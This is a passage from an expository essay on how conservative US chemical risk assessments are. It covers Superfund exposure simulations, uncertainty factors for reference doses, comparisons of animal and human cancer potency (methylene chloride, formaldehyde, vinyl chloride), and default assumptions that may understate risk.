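At one site, the official method came close to its target. In *Use of Monte Carlo simulation for human exposure assessment at a Superfund site*, Smith (1994), who worked for the EPA, studied volatile solvents that people near an industrial site in the northeastern United States took in by drinking the water and showering in it. He varied concentrations, contact rates and how often people were exposed. The official estimate for effects other than cancer fell between the 90th and 95th percentiles, as intended. The official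 cancer estimate fell in the wide interval between the 95th percentile and the maximum, and Smith judged it "reasonably protective".

Cullen applied her two measures to five published simulations and found the same unevenness, with conservatism compounding dramatically in some and much less in others. Poulter writes that high-end estimates sometimes exceed the 95th percentile by a factor of a hundred or more, but her only numerical example is the chloroform assessment. The factors these studies report for particular cases are below ten.

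### Where the compounding comes from

Inputs that risk assessors at the Oak Ridge laboratory compiled for the Department of Energy show why the results differ so much. In *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models*, Dawoud and Purucker (1996) set the EPA's standard values for residents beside distributions from the research literature. The table below lists the inputs for drinking contaminated groundwater. The last column, worked out from the distributions, gives the share of people whose own value would produce a lower risk than the default.

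| Input | EPA default | Average in the distribution | People with a less risky value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap water, liters per day | 2 | 1.26 | 88% |
| Days exposed per year | 350 | 297 | 94% |
| Years at the address | 30 | 11.4 | 93% |
| Body weight, kg | 70 | 77 | 68% |

None of the four defaults reaches the 95th percentile for its input, but if the inputs are independent, multiplying them gives an intake at about the 98th percentile. That intake is about 1.6 times the true 95th percentile and five times the average. The number of years people stay at an address accounts for about three quarters of the spread in the result.

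In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya credit Cullen with the point that usually only a few variables are uncertain enough to affect the spread of the answer. Compounding is then slight, as the percentile formula implies. It becomes large when several inputs vary a lot and the assessor takes a high value for each, or when a default lies outside the realistic range.

The EPA's default for swallowing contaminated soil was unrealistically high. It assumed that an adult swallows 100 milligrams of soil a day, all of it from contaminated ground. In Dawoud and Purucker's distributions, an adult never swallows more than 50 milligrams a day, and at most half of that is contaminated. For a 70-kilogram adult, the default intake is nearly four times the highest intake in the distributions and about 17 times the average across all adults. Because nobody in the simulated population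 reaches the default intake, it can't be assigned a percentile.

For young children, by contrast, the default of 200 milligrams a day almost equals the average of the distribution. Two defaults from the same agency, for the same pathway, therefore differ greatly in how cautious they are, as Finkel had conceded about particular defaults. This is a good reason not to speak of Superfund estimates as if they were all equally conservative.

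### The EPA's reply

EPA staff responded to the criticism of compounding in the 2004 paper *Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*. They agreed that multiplying 95th percentiles has the effect critics describe when all the inputs vary equally, but said this is rare in practice. In their example, a chemical's concentration varies by three orders of magnitude while the other factors vary by about 25 percent either way. An assessor who uses the mean concentration and 95th percentiles for everything else gets an estimate much closer to the mean of the result than to its 95th percentile. The staff said Superfund's method is similar.

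The arithmetic is correct. If the three orders of magnitude cover the middle 95 percent of concentrations and there are three other factors, the estimate falls at about the 89th percentile and is about twice the mean. Using the 95th percentile for the concentration and averages for the other factors would instead have put the estimate at the 95th percentile.

But the staff paper justifies using the mean concentration by assuming that a person is equally likely to be anywhere in the contaminated area. If so, the concentration each person is exposed to averages out to about the same value over many years, and the differences between people come from the other factors, all of which the assessor has set high. The estimate in the example is then at the 99.8th percentile again, but it is only a third higher than the true 95th percentile because the other factors vary so little. So the agency's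 example supports the conclusion that the overestimate is small, though not for the reason the agency gave.

The concentration carries some extra caution of its own. Assessors use an upper confidence limit on the mean, a figure that allows for having taken too few samples. With three samples from a one-acre site it can be far above the measured mean, and with 300 it will be close to it. Critics sometimes treat this limit as if it were the 95th percentile of the samples, which is a different quantity. The staff also pointed out that a 95th percentile can be lower than a mean. If 97 soil samples contain 1 part per million and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700, the 95th percentile is 1 and the mean is 19.5. (The paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 1.947.)

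Some of the agency's programs adjust the percentile to suit the data. When pesticide regulators know that their measurements clearly overstate workers' exposure, they may regulate at the 70th or 80th percentile. For residues in food, where the data reflect real diets more closely, they may use the 99.9th. Anyone who compared only the percentiles would misjudge how cautious one decision is relative to the other.

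The staff concluded that combining defaults "does not result in exaggerated estimates", but undercut this in the same paragraph by writing that nobody can determine where an estimate lies in the plausible range without a detailed uncertainty analysis. They also repeated the National Research Council's 1994 remark that there was little empirical evidence of EPA estimates markedly above the usual 95th or 99th percentile benchmarks. By 2004, studies like those of the chloroform and dioxin cases had provided some evidence, and it pointed to moderate overestimates.

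### Limits built from factors of ten

Assessors multiply defaults most literally when they apply safety factors for effects other than cancer. Toxicologists usually assume that a low enough dose of a substance has no effect, so they start from the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals.

Suppose rats tolerate 50 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day in a three-month study. The assessor divides this dose by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, by 10 again for unusually sensitive people, and by 10 once more for exposure over a lifetime instead of three months. The resulting limit is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 3.5 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. If even the lowest dose in the study had harmed the rats, the assessor would divide by 10 a fourth time.

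Baird and colleagues (1996), in *Noncancer Risk Assessment*, proposed replacing the fixed factors with probability distributions. Swartout, Price, Dourson and colleagues (1998), in *A Probabilistic Framework for the Reference Dose*, used the same generic distribution for every factor, with a minimum of 1, a median of about 3 and a 95th percentile of 10. They simulated the product of the distributions and took its 95th percentile as the combined factor.

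In 2000, Gaylor and Kodell instead used data on how the actual ratios vary from chemical to chemical, such as the ratio of the lowest harmful dose to the highest harmless one. From these data they derived a "rule of 3s" to cover about 95 percent of chemicals. An assessor with one gap to fill divides by 33, and triples that divisor for each additional gap. The table compares these proposals with the literal product and with the Food Standards Agency report's figures for factors that cover only uncertainty.

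| Gaps in the evidence | Tens multiplied | Swartout and colleagues | Gaylor and Kodell | FSA report, pure uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 33 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 51 | 100 | 26 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 234 | 300 | 54 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,040 | 900 | 100 |

With three gaps, the rat example's limit would rise from 0.05 to 0.21 using Swartout and colleagues' figures, or to 0.17 using Gaylor and Kodell's, so the official limit is three to four times stricter than a 95 percent standard requires. With four gaps it would be about ten times stricter, but in practice the EPA divides by no more than 3,000, which makes the limit only about three times stricter.

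Gaylor and Kodell's column quantifies their 1999 conclusion about single factors and their product. By their standard, one factor of 10 is too small, two are about right, and the product becomes excessive with three or more. A well-studied chemical with only one gap in its data gets the smallest margin, and a poorly studied one gets the largest. People are therefore not equally protected from different chemicals, though some would defend the larger margin as a penalty for ignorance. The published limit does not show this difference in protection.

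### Protection against what?

All of these proposals still aim to find a dose that causes no harm. The World Health Organization's chemical safety program replaced that aim with a more exact one in its *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2014). An assessor chooses the size of an effect, the share of people who may suffer it, and the confidence required, then estimates the dose that meets all three criteria. For example, the result might be the dose at which, with 95 percent confidence, no more than 1 percent of people lose a tenth of some bodily function.

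*Beyond the RfD* (Chiu, Axelrad, Dalaijamts and colleagues, 2018) applied this framework to 1,464 existing limits for 608 chemicals. The old limits were generally within a factor of ten of the dose newly estimated to affect 1 percent of people. For people exposed at an old limit, the upper confidence bound on the share affected was often several percent.

This result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that multiplying factors of ten produces absurdly safe doses. But it doesn't show that several percent of people are being harmed, because the figure is an upper bound, the best estimate is lower, and few people are exposed right at the limit. The effects also range from altered blood chemistry to death, so the same incidence can be trivial for one chemical and unacceptable for another. The largest source of uncertainty was that many of the old studies lacked a properly fitted dose-response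 curve. The second largest was how much people differ in sensitivity.

Later work has extended the method. The perchloroethylene calculation described earlier applied it to a single well-studied solvent, and Aurisano, Jolliet, Chiu and colleagues (2023) used it to derive probabilistic limits for 10,145 chemicals, most of which had no regulatory assessment.

Martin, Martin and Kortenkamp (2013) argued in *Dispelling Urban Myths about Default Uncertainty Factors in Chemical Risk Assessment* that the default factors are not worst cases. The usual factor of 100 multiplies 10 for differences between animals and people by 10 for differences among people. They studied its history and found that toxicologists had meant it to be adequate for typical chemicals, not to cover extreme ones. They also rejected the claim that surplus caution in the factors protects people exposed to many chemicals together.

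They mainly argue that nobody can call a factor conservative without first saying what level of protection it should achieve. They put the generally accepted level at an added incidence of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and argue that no one can tell whether the tolerable doses meet it. Animal studies with a few dozen rats per group cannot detect effects anywhere near that rare.

This argument counts more against confident claims of safety than against the algebra of compounding. Several factors of ten multiplied together can be at a very high percentile of the ratios that toxicologists have measured and still leave more people affected than regulators would accept, because the starting dose was not harmless. Chiu and colleagues used a target of 1 percent, which is a thousand times the higher of Martin and colleagues' two figures, so a limit that looks about right by Chiu's target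 could look lax by Martin's.

### What a simulation takes for granted

Martin and colleagues also observed that the result of multiplying factors probabilistically depends on the distributions the analyst picks. The same is true of exposure, as Dawoud and Purucker's inputs show. Their distribution for years at one address describes homeowners, who stay 11.4 years on average, but the same survey gave an average of 4.6 years for all households, including renters. With the distribution for all households, the default estimate for groundwater falls at about the 99.5th percentile instead of the 98th, and is 3.6 times the true 95th percentile instead of 1.6 times.

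Estimates of how much soil children swallow depend even more on the choice of distribution. Dawoud and Purucker relied on a researcher who had suggested 100 milligrams a day for an average child and 500 for the most exposed. They made 100 the peak of a triangular distribution running from 5 to 500, which has an average of 202. The EPA's default of 200 looks typical only because of that choice. Another group had proposed a flat distribution from 5 to 50 milligrams, and the EPA's default is four times its maximum.

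Ferson and colleagues object to filling gaps with standard shapes like these. An analyst who knows only the lowest and highest possible values will often choose a flat distribution, and so assume without evidence that all values in between are equally likely. They recommend instead calculating bounds that enclose every distribution consistent with the evidence.

These bounds can be very wide. Suppose that a child's soil intake is between 0 and 500 milligrams a day and averages 100. The 95th percentile is lowest if 5 percent of children eat 500 and all the rest eat the same smaller amount, x. For the average to come out right:

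0.95x + 0.05 × 500 = 100, so x is about 79

At the other extreme, if a fifth of children eat 500 and the rest eat nothing, the 95th percentile is 500. The range and the average alone therefore show only that the 95th percentile is between 79 and 500. A triangular distribution would give one number in that interval without showing how little evidence supported it.

Ferson and colleagues argue that their method still avoids the excesses of worst-case analysis, since it rules out the same impossible outcomes as a simulation does. That may not be much help to a regulator who needs a single clean-up level. Greenland (2004), in *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology*, criticized a study that put bounds on the causes of lung cancer. The researchers had taken 0.70 as the lowest plausible share due to smoking without saying how sure they were of it. He suspected that they had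 picked a round number, and would have chosen 0.67 or 0.75 if their society counted in twelves. One could suspect the same of the toxicologists' 10. Greenland thought that a sound bounding analysis takes so much work that one may as well do a full probabilistic analysis.

Simple simulations also assume that the inputs are independent, which sometimes overstates the risk and sometimes understates it. Poulter notes that the children who eat the most soil are unlikely to eat only the most contaminated soil, so multiplying the two extremes exaggerates the risk. But Greenland points out that unhealthy behaviors, surroundings and jobs tend to cluster in the same people. In the groundwater example, if long-term residents also drank more tap water, with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two inputs, the default would fall from the 98th percentile to the 96th. It would then be only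 15 percent above the true 95th percentile, so most of the apparent excess would disappear. An analyst can include such correlations in a simulation, but this requires data on how the inputs vary together, and surveys usually measure them one at a time.

The simpler studies combine variability and uncertainty in a single curve, so their percentiles have no clear meaning. A risk at the 95th percentile may belong to an unusually exposed person or to an average person whose risk the assessor is unusually unsure about. The EPA's guidance recommends separating variability from uncertainty and describes a two-level simulation for doing so. The outer level draws possible versions of the population, and the inner level draws people from each one. An assessor could then report that 10 percent of residents probably face a risk above 1 in a million, and that the share is almost certainly below 20 percent.

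Poulter worried that using probability distributions would shut the public out. Anyone can check a point estimate with a pocket calculator, but few residents of a contaminated neighborhood can judge whether a lognormal curve suits the data on tap water. Companies can hire people who can, while federal grants for technical advice to communities near Superfund sites were capped at $50,000. She expected people to argue less about which single number to use and more about the shape of the distributions. That seems right, and it is harder for outsiders to notice the choice of a curve than the choice of a high number.

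The largest omission in the exposure studies is a distribution for potency. Smith's simulation used single values for the relation between dose and response. The EPA's 2001 guidance requires assessors to do the same for human health at Superfund sites, although it lets them use distributions of toxicity for wildlife. The 95th-percentile risk from such a simulation is therefore a 95th-percentile exposure multiplied by a potency that may be an upper bound.

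Some compounding therefore remains. If the 95th percentile of exposure is ten times its median, and the potency value is a 95th percentile three times its median, the reported "95th-percentile risk" is actually at about the 98.6th percentile and is 2.3 times the true 95th percentile. Poulter cites commentators who expected simulations that included potency to differ even more from the official estimates.

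Uncertainty about which theory of low-dose risk is correct is difficult to include, because no experiment can check the odds that experts give to each theory. When one group included such odds in an assessment of formaldehyde, its median and 90th-percentile risks differed by many orders of magnitude. For the solvent methylene chloride, a study simulated the uncertainty in a detailed model of how the body processes the chemical, and a commenter claimed that such models made the risk estimate less uncertain. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace hazards, replied that "quantification of uncertainty does not equate with reducing uncertainty", and that the simulation could understate the remaining uncertainty if the model's assumptions were wrong.

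## Checking estimates against observed cancers and measured exposures

Simulations compare an official estimate with distributions that an analyst chose, and most hold potency fixed. Analysts need evidence from outside the calculation to tell whether the official estimates are too high. For potency, that evidence comes mainly from people exposed to a chemical at work or through medicine, at doses high enough that extra cancers might be detectable.

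### What a study with no excess cancers can show

Many studies of exposed people find no extra cancers, but Goodman and Wilson (1991), in *Predicting the Carcinogenicity of Chemicals in Humans from Rodent Bioassay Data*, point out that such a result only sets an upper limit on a chemical's potency. The potency may still be above zero, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict animal tests that found many cancers.

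Imagine 2,000 workers whose dose of some chemical, averaged over their lives, is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight per day. At ordinary rates 20 of them would die of lung cancer, and exactly 20 do. The chemical may still have killed a few, because chance can hold a count below its expected value. If the expected number were really 29, a count of 20 or fewer would still occur about one time in twenty. At the usual 95 percent confidence, then, the study rules out more than about 9 added deaths:

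highest potency = 9 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 1 = 0.0045 per mg/kg per day

If animal tests give a potency of 0.02, they predict 40 added deaths, and the study refutes that prediction. If they give 0.0025, they predict 5, which the study can't refute and probably couldn't confirm either. The count would have to reach 29 to be a statistically significant excess over 20, and if the true expectation is 25, that happens only about one time in four.

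The same reasoning applies to animal tests that detect no cancers. Doctors had long linked benzene to leukemia in people, but as of 1978 no rodent test had shown that benzene caused cancer. According to Goodman and Wilson, some people mistakenly concluded from this that rodents were less sensitive to benzene than humans. The early tests were too small or too short to detect an effect of the expected size, and later ones found tumors at about the rates that the human data implied.

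Ennever and colleagues examined 20 chemicals for which at least one human study had found no evidence of cancer. Rodent tests were positive for 19 of them, so they concluded that these tests are very poor at identifying chemicals that are harmless to people. Goodman and Wilson instead took 22 chemicals and used each one's potency at the most sensitive site in rodents to predict how many extra cancers the best human study should have found, given its doses and years of follow-up. The human evidence was consistent with the prediction for 18 chemicals and too limited to use for two. The two were inconsistent for actinomycin D, a cancer drug, and vinylidene chloride, but the rodent test of actinomycin D was unsuitable for the comparison and the human dose of vinylidene chloride was uncertain.

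This answers Ennever's group well but only weakly supports the rodent potencies. Where a human study had found no significant excess, a chemical passed if its rodent potency was too low to predict any cases among the people studied, so a potency a hundred times lower would also have passed.

### The Kodak workers

Methylene chloride, a solvent that causes lung and liver tumors in mice, shows how much the result of a check depends on which prediction is tested. Stayner and Bailer (1993) describe two groups that used the same study of Kodak workers and came to opposite conclusions. Hearne and colleagues calculated the number of lung and liver cancer deaths implied by the EPA's upper-bound potency and found that it was significantly higher than the number observed. Tollefson, Lorentzen and colleagues (1990), in *Comparison of the Cancer Risk of Methylene Chloride Predicted from Animal Bioassay*,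 used the predicted number of cases to calculate the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an excess of that size. They disagreed with the Hearne group's conclusion that the human and animal results conflicted.

Results like these can be consistent with each other. In the imaginary group of 2,000, the study would rule out an upper bound that implied 15 added deaths but not a best estimate that implied 5, and it would probably miss those 5 deaths even if they were real. Hearne's comparison is more relevant to compounding because it used the kind of figure that regulators relied on. But an upper bound is meant to exceed the true risk, so showing that it does is little help in judging whether the margin is excessive.

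Longer follow-up was inconclusive. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) reports that a 1999 update on two overlapping groups of Kodak workers found small increases in several cancers, none of them statistically significant. A 2001 analysis that pooled four groups of exposed workers found that their rate of pancreatic cancer was 1.42 times the normal rate. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.80 to 2.53, so the data are consistent with anything from a rate 20 percent below normal to one about two and a half times normal.

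### Animal and human potencies side by side

For some chemicals, human studies do find excess cancers, and analysts can estimate a human potency to compare with the animal one. Allen, Crump and Shipp (1988), in *Correlation between Carcinogenic Potency of Chemicals in Animals and Humans*, did this for 23 chemicals, including asbestos, benzene, cigarette smoke, estrogens and several drugs. They included every chemical for which they could find reasonably strong evidence of cancer in people or animals and enough data to estimate a potency in both. They measured potency by the TD25, the daily dose that would cause cancer in a quarter of those who would not otherwise get it. They analyzed the animal data in many ways, varying the conversion from animal to human doses and including or excluding benign tumors. Almost all of the methods gave potencies that correlated strongly with the human ones,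 with coefficients as high as 0.9.

A correlation cannot show whether estimates are too high, although defenders of the EPA's methods have cited this result. If every animal potency were a hundred times the human one, the ranking would be the same and the correlation just as strong.

Goodman and Wilson plotted the animal and human values against each other and judged that the best single conversion factor was about 1, with doses measured per kilogram of body weight. A lognormal curve around that value, with a standard deviation of a factor of 5, fitted reasonably well. They concluded that the EPA's conversion by surface area was more likely to overestimate the risk than underestimate it.

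Their curve makes it possible to say how conservative this default was:

| Animal | EPA's factor | Percentile on the curve | Factor ÷ mean of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 5.9 | 86 | 1.6 |
| Mouse | 13 | 94 | 3.6 |

So the conversion by surface area was a real upper bound for mice and a milder one for rats. The exaggeration looks much larger against the curve's median of 1 than against its mean of about 3.7. The mean is higher because a few chemicals may be far more potent in people than in rodents.

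Much of this comparison depends on rough data. Most of the human exposures were short and unmeasured, so analysts had to reconstruct the doses from old reports. If they underestimated a dose, they would overestimate the human potency, and the animal estimate would look less conservative than it is. Allen and colleagues had not published their detailed calculations, so Goodman and Wilson could not judge how reliable the human figures were. They also stressed that the data were consistent with a conversion factor of 1 but did not prove it.

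The comparison also shows only how well rodents predict the effect of high doses on people, so it cannot test the straight line that the EPA drew from those doses down to low ones.

Even at high doses, predictions that are accurate on average can be far off for any one chemical. With a standard deviation of a factor of 5, the prediction for about one chemical in twenty would be too high or too low by more than a factor of 23. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) puts the possible error at a factor of 100 or more.

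Goodman and Wilson's own example, gasoline fumes, is a warning about close agreement. They started from the highest kidney-cancer death rate reported among fuel workers, 0.15 percent, and subtracted the ordinary rate of 0.071 percent. Dividing by an estimated dose of 2.8 milligrams per kilogram per day gave a human potency of 0.00028. In a rodent study, five of 100 male rats developed malignant kidney tumors at 120 milligrams per kilogram per day, for a potency of 0.00042. The two figures differ by only a factor of 1.5. (Goodman and Wilson wrote that correcting for the length of a working life would lower the human figure. It should raise it, since averaging the workers' exposure over a lifetime gives a smaller dose for the same excess.)

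But the agreement may be a coincidence, because two potencies can match even when the cancers have different causes. Finkel pointed out in 1989 that the rats' kidney tumors seemed to depend on a protein that may exist only in male rats. If so, the tumors would not be evidence of a risk to people, and the true human risk might be zero. Other researchers later disputed that explanation.

### Is the correlation an artifact?

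Some statisticians thought much of the agreement between species came from the way laboratories design animal tests. Their argument concerned rats and mice, for which there are far more data than for people. Laboratories give the highest dose the animals can tolerate. If that dose causes a statistically significant number of tumors but not a tumor in every animal, the chemical's potency must lie in a narrow range. According to the National Research Council, the dose that gives tumors to half the animals must be within a factor of about 32 of the highest tolerated dose, while carcinogens as a whole vary in potency by a factor of nearly 10 million.

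Rats and mice tolerate similar doses of most chemicals. Freedman, Gold and Slone (1993) explain in *How tautological are inter-species correlations of carcinogenic potency?* that measured potencies in the two species will therefore correlate even if tumors in one species poorly predict tumors in the other. A chemical that was much less potent in mice than in rats would often produce no significant result in mice, and so would drop out of the comparison.

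The objection seems weaker for people, since nobody sets a factory worker's exposure at the highest tolerable dose. But it does apply to cancer drugs, which doctors often give in doses limited by toxicity. Kaldor and colleagues (1988) estimated how potent 15 of these drugs were in causing later leukemia in patients, but found animal values for only five. Three related drugs ranked in a similar order in people and animals. Actinomycin D, the most potent of the five in rats, caused no leukemia in patients at the doses they could tolerate. Kaldor's group thought animal data might help rank the drugs but warned against using them to predict the size of the human risk.

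### Predictions that changed when data arrived

An agency's own revisions offer another test. If its defaults are very cautious, new data on a chemical should usually bring the estimate down.

Formaldehyde is the clearest case of a large reduction. The National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, the appendix that opposed plausible conservatism, gives three successive upper bounds on the cancer risk from breathing air with 1 part per million of formaldehyde:

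| Basis for the dose that reaches the tissue | Upper bound on risk | Most cancers among 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Default assumption | 0.016 | 160 |
| Measurements in rats | 0.0028 | 28 |
| Measurements in monkeys | 0.00033 | about 3 |

The measurements were of DNA–protein cross-links, chemical damage that shows how much formaldehyde enters the tissue where a cancer might start. The default had related tumors to the concentration in the air. The two revisions cut the upper bound by factors of about 6 and 8, or about 48 combined.

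If the last figure is right, the first one was far too high even as an upper bound. The revisions replace one way of estimating the dose with a better-supported one, but they still need a curve to turn dose into risk, and they do not compare a prediction with human cancers. The plausible range shrank from 0–0.016 to 0–0.00033, which the appendix presents as a substantial reduction in uncertainty. The largest plausible risk did fall, but the range included zero in every version, so the data had not established that formaldehyde was dangerous at this level.

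In 1987 the EPA made a similar revision for methylene chloride, cutting its estimate of the solvent's potency by a factor of 8.8. It had adopted chemical industry researchers' model of how the bodies of mice and humans distribute and break down the solvent. The researchers had argued for a 144-fold cut, but the EPA did not accept all of their assumptions.

The model needs 46 numbers, 23 for each species, including organ weights, blood flows and rates of enzyme activity. Some are hard to measure in mice, and researchers must infer some of the human ones from the mouse values. The EPA used a best estimate for each number. Portier and Kaplan, of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, instead gave each one a plausible range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation of 1,000 draws. Finkel reports that the 95th percentile of their potency estimates was higher than the EPA's original figure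 and more than ten times the revised one.

Finkel used the result to argue that the new science might even justify an increase in the potency estimate. The result shows only that the EPA had changed both the model and the degree of caution. The old potency came from an upper limit and the new one from best estimates, so the 8.8-fold cut overstates the effect of the new biology alone.

To compare the two figures roughly, suppose the revised potency is the median of a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times higher. The original figure would then be at about the 94th percentile and 3.3 times the mean. On these assumptions, the EPA's old estimate was a fairly ordinary upper bound, while the revised figure was well below the mean. Portier and Kaplan's 95th percentile was somewhat more than ten times the revised figure, which would make the old estimate slightly less conservative.

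### Emissions and measured exposure

New data on the smelter in Tacoma, Washington, led the EPA to cut its estimate of arsenic from the main stacks about fourfold. Elizabeth Anderson, one of the critics Finkel was answering, had cited the smelter as a case where better data showed that an estimate had been too cautious. Finkel points out that the EPA also found it had underestimated the arsenic escaping from valves and leaks by about a factor of two.

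Leaks occur close to the ground, where people breathe, so a kilogram from a leaky valve does more harm than a kilogram from a tall stack. Finkel says the net effect on the risk tended toward a balance. Doubling the risk from leaks and dividing the risk from stacks by four would cancel exactly if leaks accounted for about 43 percent of the original risk, since 2 × 43 + 57 ÷ 4 is about 100. Anyone who looked only at the stacks would have concluded that the Tacoma estimate was four times too high.

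The next step, from emissions to the air people breathe, has had less scrutiny in this debate. Finkel noted that the standard models of how pollution spreads assume terrain without hills, valleys or buildings. On real terrain they overpredict in some places and underpredict in others, particularly near the source, where concentrations are highest. They also leave out a common change in the weather that can briefly bring much more pollution down to ground level. These are reasons to expect errors in both directions, but Finkel did not compare modeled concentrations with measured ones to find out how large the errors were or which direction was more common.

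Finkel also wrote the National Academies appendix in favor of conservative defaults, where he told the EPA to compare its figures with such "reality checks", including physical limits on emissions and measured concentrations in the air. He reported that some people thought the few available checks suggested that existing estimates of exposure, potency and risk were "not markedly conservative". Two of the five works he cited for this, by Cullen and by Finley and Paustenbach, were simulation studies, and Finley and Paustenbach's had found official estimates too high. The claim therefore had little observational support for exposure.

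### Which risks can be checked, and who checks them

A direct check works only for large risks. If a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, a lifetime study would need more than 4 billion people to have an even chance of detecting an added risk of 1 in 100,000. For a rarer disease, such as kidney cancer at the rate Goodman and Wilson used, 19 million would be enough. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* describes human studies as often too insensitive to identify a hazard unless the risk is high or the cancer is unusual. The checks therefore come from high doses and strong effects, while most of the argument over conservatism is about low doses, where the shape of the dose-response curve matters most.

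The chemicals in the comparisons are not a random sample. Human potency is easiest to estimate for chemicals that have noticeably harmed people. If a chemical is potent in mice and harmless to people, the human data give only an upper limit on its potency in people, so the cases where animal tests most overstate human potency are the hardest to quantify. Goodman and Wilson add that once a chemical is known to cause cancer in people, governments try to ban it and researchers lose interest in testing it on animals.

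This helps explain why later reviewers could seem to disagree so sharply. *Moving forward in carcinogenicity assessment* notes that every human carcinogen adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. *Cell proliferation and carcinogenesis* describes a growing realization that long-term rodent tests frequently fail to predict effects in people. Both can be true, because animal tests may detect nearly every human carcinogen and still give many false positives, especially since about half of the chemicals that American government programs tested at the highest tolerated doses were positive.

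Reassessments also have a selection problem. Regulators had little money to gather more data on substances they had already assessed, so they relied mostly on companies and industry groups, which had good reason to pick chemicals whose estimates they expected to fall. The EPA's rules strengthened this tendency. Finkel observed that because the agency used whichever animal test gave the highest potency, another test could raise the official figure but not lower it, so a company had almost no incentive to pay for one. A new model of how the body handles a chemical, however, could lower the figure a great deal.

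Finkel thought that over the previous decade researchers had put far more money and attention into reasons a risk might be lower, such as safe thresholds or people being less sensitive than rodents, than into reasons it might be higher. He did not call this imbalance improper, and wanted the EPA to make use of it. If the agency starts with a cautious default, industry has a motive to find out whether it is wrong. If the agency started with a low figure, few people would have both the money and the motive to show that the risk was higher. But under such a system official estimates will mostly fall, whether or not the defaults were too high on average, and no one can tell from the formaldehyde revisions how typical they are.

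Epidemiologists have biases that run the opposite way. They have trouble publishing studies that find nothing, and according to Finkel, some people suspect them of choosing workplaces where they expect to find a problem. Published human studies may therefore overstate potency and make estimates based on animal studies look less conservative than they are.

The dispute over selection and interpretation continued with newer chemicals. In 2010 the EPA used mouse data to assess chloroprene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and put the added lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 2,000 for each microgram per cubic meter of air. Sax, Gentry and colleagues pointed out in *Extended Analysis and Evidence Integration of Chloroprene as a Human Carcinogen* (2019) that this was among the highest potencies for any known or probable human carcinogen. All five researchers worked for consulting firms, which doesn't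 discredit their analysis but does suggest that which chemicals get reassessed still depends partly on who will pay for the work.

A fairer test would fix the list of chemicals before anyone knew the results. The closest example in Finkel's account is a study of three chemicals by Swenberg and colleagues at the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology. They redrew the dose-response curves using chemical changes to DNA instead of tumor counts. One curve stayed straight. Another became steeper at high doses, which would support a lower estimate of the risk to the public, and the third became steeper at low doses, which would support a higher one.

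## Defaults that understate risk

If a chemical's dose-response curve is steeper at low doses than at high ones, as in one of Swenberg's three cases, a straight line from the high doses down to zero underestimates the risk. Yet Finkel noted in 1989 that analysts almost universally described the straight line as the most conservative plausible choice, and that nobody had tried to check this until shortly before then. Estimates can also be too low because of the standard assumptions that everyone is equally susceptible to cancer, that the risks from separate exposures simply add up, and that the assessor has thought of every route of exposure.

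### The straight line

The main check was by Bailar, Crouch and colleagues (1988), in *One‐Hit Models of Carcinogenesis*. The one-hit formula is a version of the straight line:

added risk = 1 − e^(−b × dose)

At low doses this formula is almost exactly a straight line with slope b. At high doses it flattens, because a risk can't exceed 100 percent. The researchers had data from 1,212 animal tests of 308 chemicals, which gave 8,432 combinations of chemical, species, sex and cancer site. For each combination, they fitted the formula to the untreated and highest-dose animals, then compared its prediction with the tumors in the middle-dose animals.

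Suppose tumors develop in none of the untreated animals and in half of those on the highest dose. At half that dose, the formula predicts tumors in 29 percent of animals. That prediction is too high if the true figure is 15 percent and too low if it is 40 percent. In the second case, a slope fitted to the half-dose group would be about 1.5 times as steep as the formula's.

Errors in both directions occurred substantially more often than chance would produce, so the formula does not behave like an upper bound in the range where it can be tested. Most public exposures are below that range, far below the middle dose in an animal test. Bailar and colleagues gave six biological reasons to expect underestimates at lower doses too, but said they could not tell whether the underestimates would occur, and that the formula might still be conservative at sufficiently low doses.

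Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, causes liver cancer in people. Researchers have tested it in animals at low doses as well as high ones. The original experiment exposed animals to 2,500 and 6,000 parts per million in air. According to Finkel, a line through those groups and the untreated animals gave a potency nine times lower than a line through eight groups exposed to 200 parts per million or less.

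Vinyl chloride does its damage only after an enzyme converts it into something more dangerous, and the enzyme can work only so fast. If the enzyme converted everything an animal breathed up to 500 parts per million and nothing beyond that, animals at 2,500 would get no more of the dangerous product than animals at 500, and a straight line drawn from their tumor rate would make the potency five times too low. A line drawn from animals at 6,000 would make it 12 times too low. An enzyme that *destroys* a carcinogen has the opposite effect when overloaded, because high doses are then more harmful per unit than low ones.

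The upper confidence limit on the slope usually adds a margin of two or three, which covers the 1.5-fold shortfall in the example above but not a ninefold one. But vinyl chloride is one chemical, and the estimate for formaldehyde fell 48-fold when better data arrived. Peto, who thought the straight line more prudent and more reasonable than assuming a safe threshold, wrote that it would substantially overestimate the risk for some carcinogens and underestimate it for others. That seems the fairest description of the default, and it means the straight line is not a full step of caution for every chemical.

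### Unequal susceptibility

The EPA applied a single cancer potency to everyone, with no counterpart to the factor of 10 used to protect unusually sensitive people from other harms. It usually took that potency from laboratory animals bred to be as alike as possible.

People vary widely in their susceptibility to cancer. Finkel notes that common influences such as diet, stress and other illnesses can change a person's susceptibility several-fold. Rare inherited conditions such as xeroderma pigmentosum can change it by factors of thousands or millions, and people who carry one copy of such a gene without symptoms may also be at higher risk. He tentatively concludes from data on lung and colorectal cancer that susceptibility follows a lognormal distribution, with about 5 percent of people 25 times more susceptible than the "average person" and 1 percent about 100 times more.

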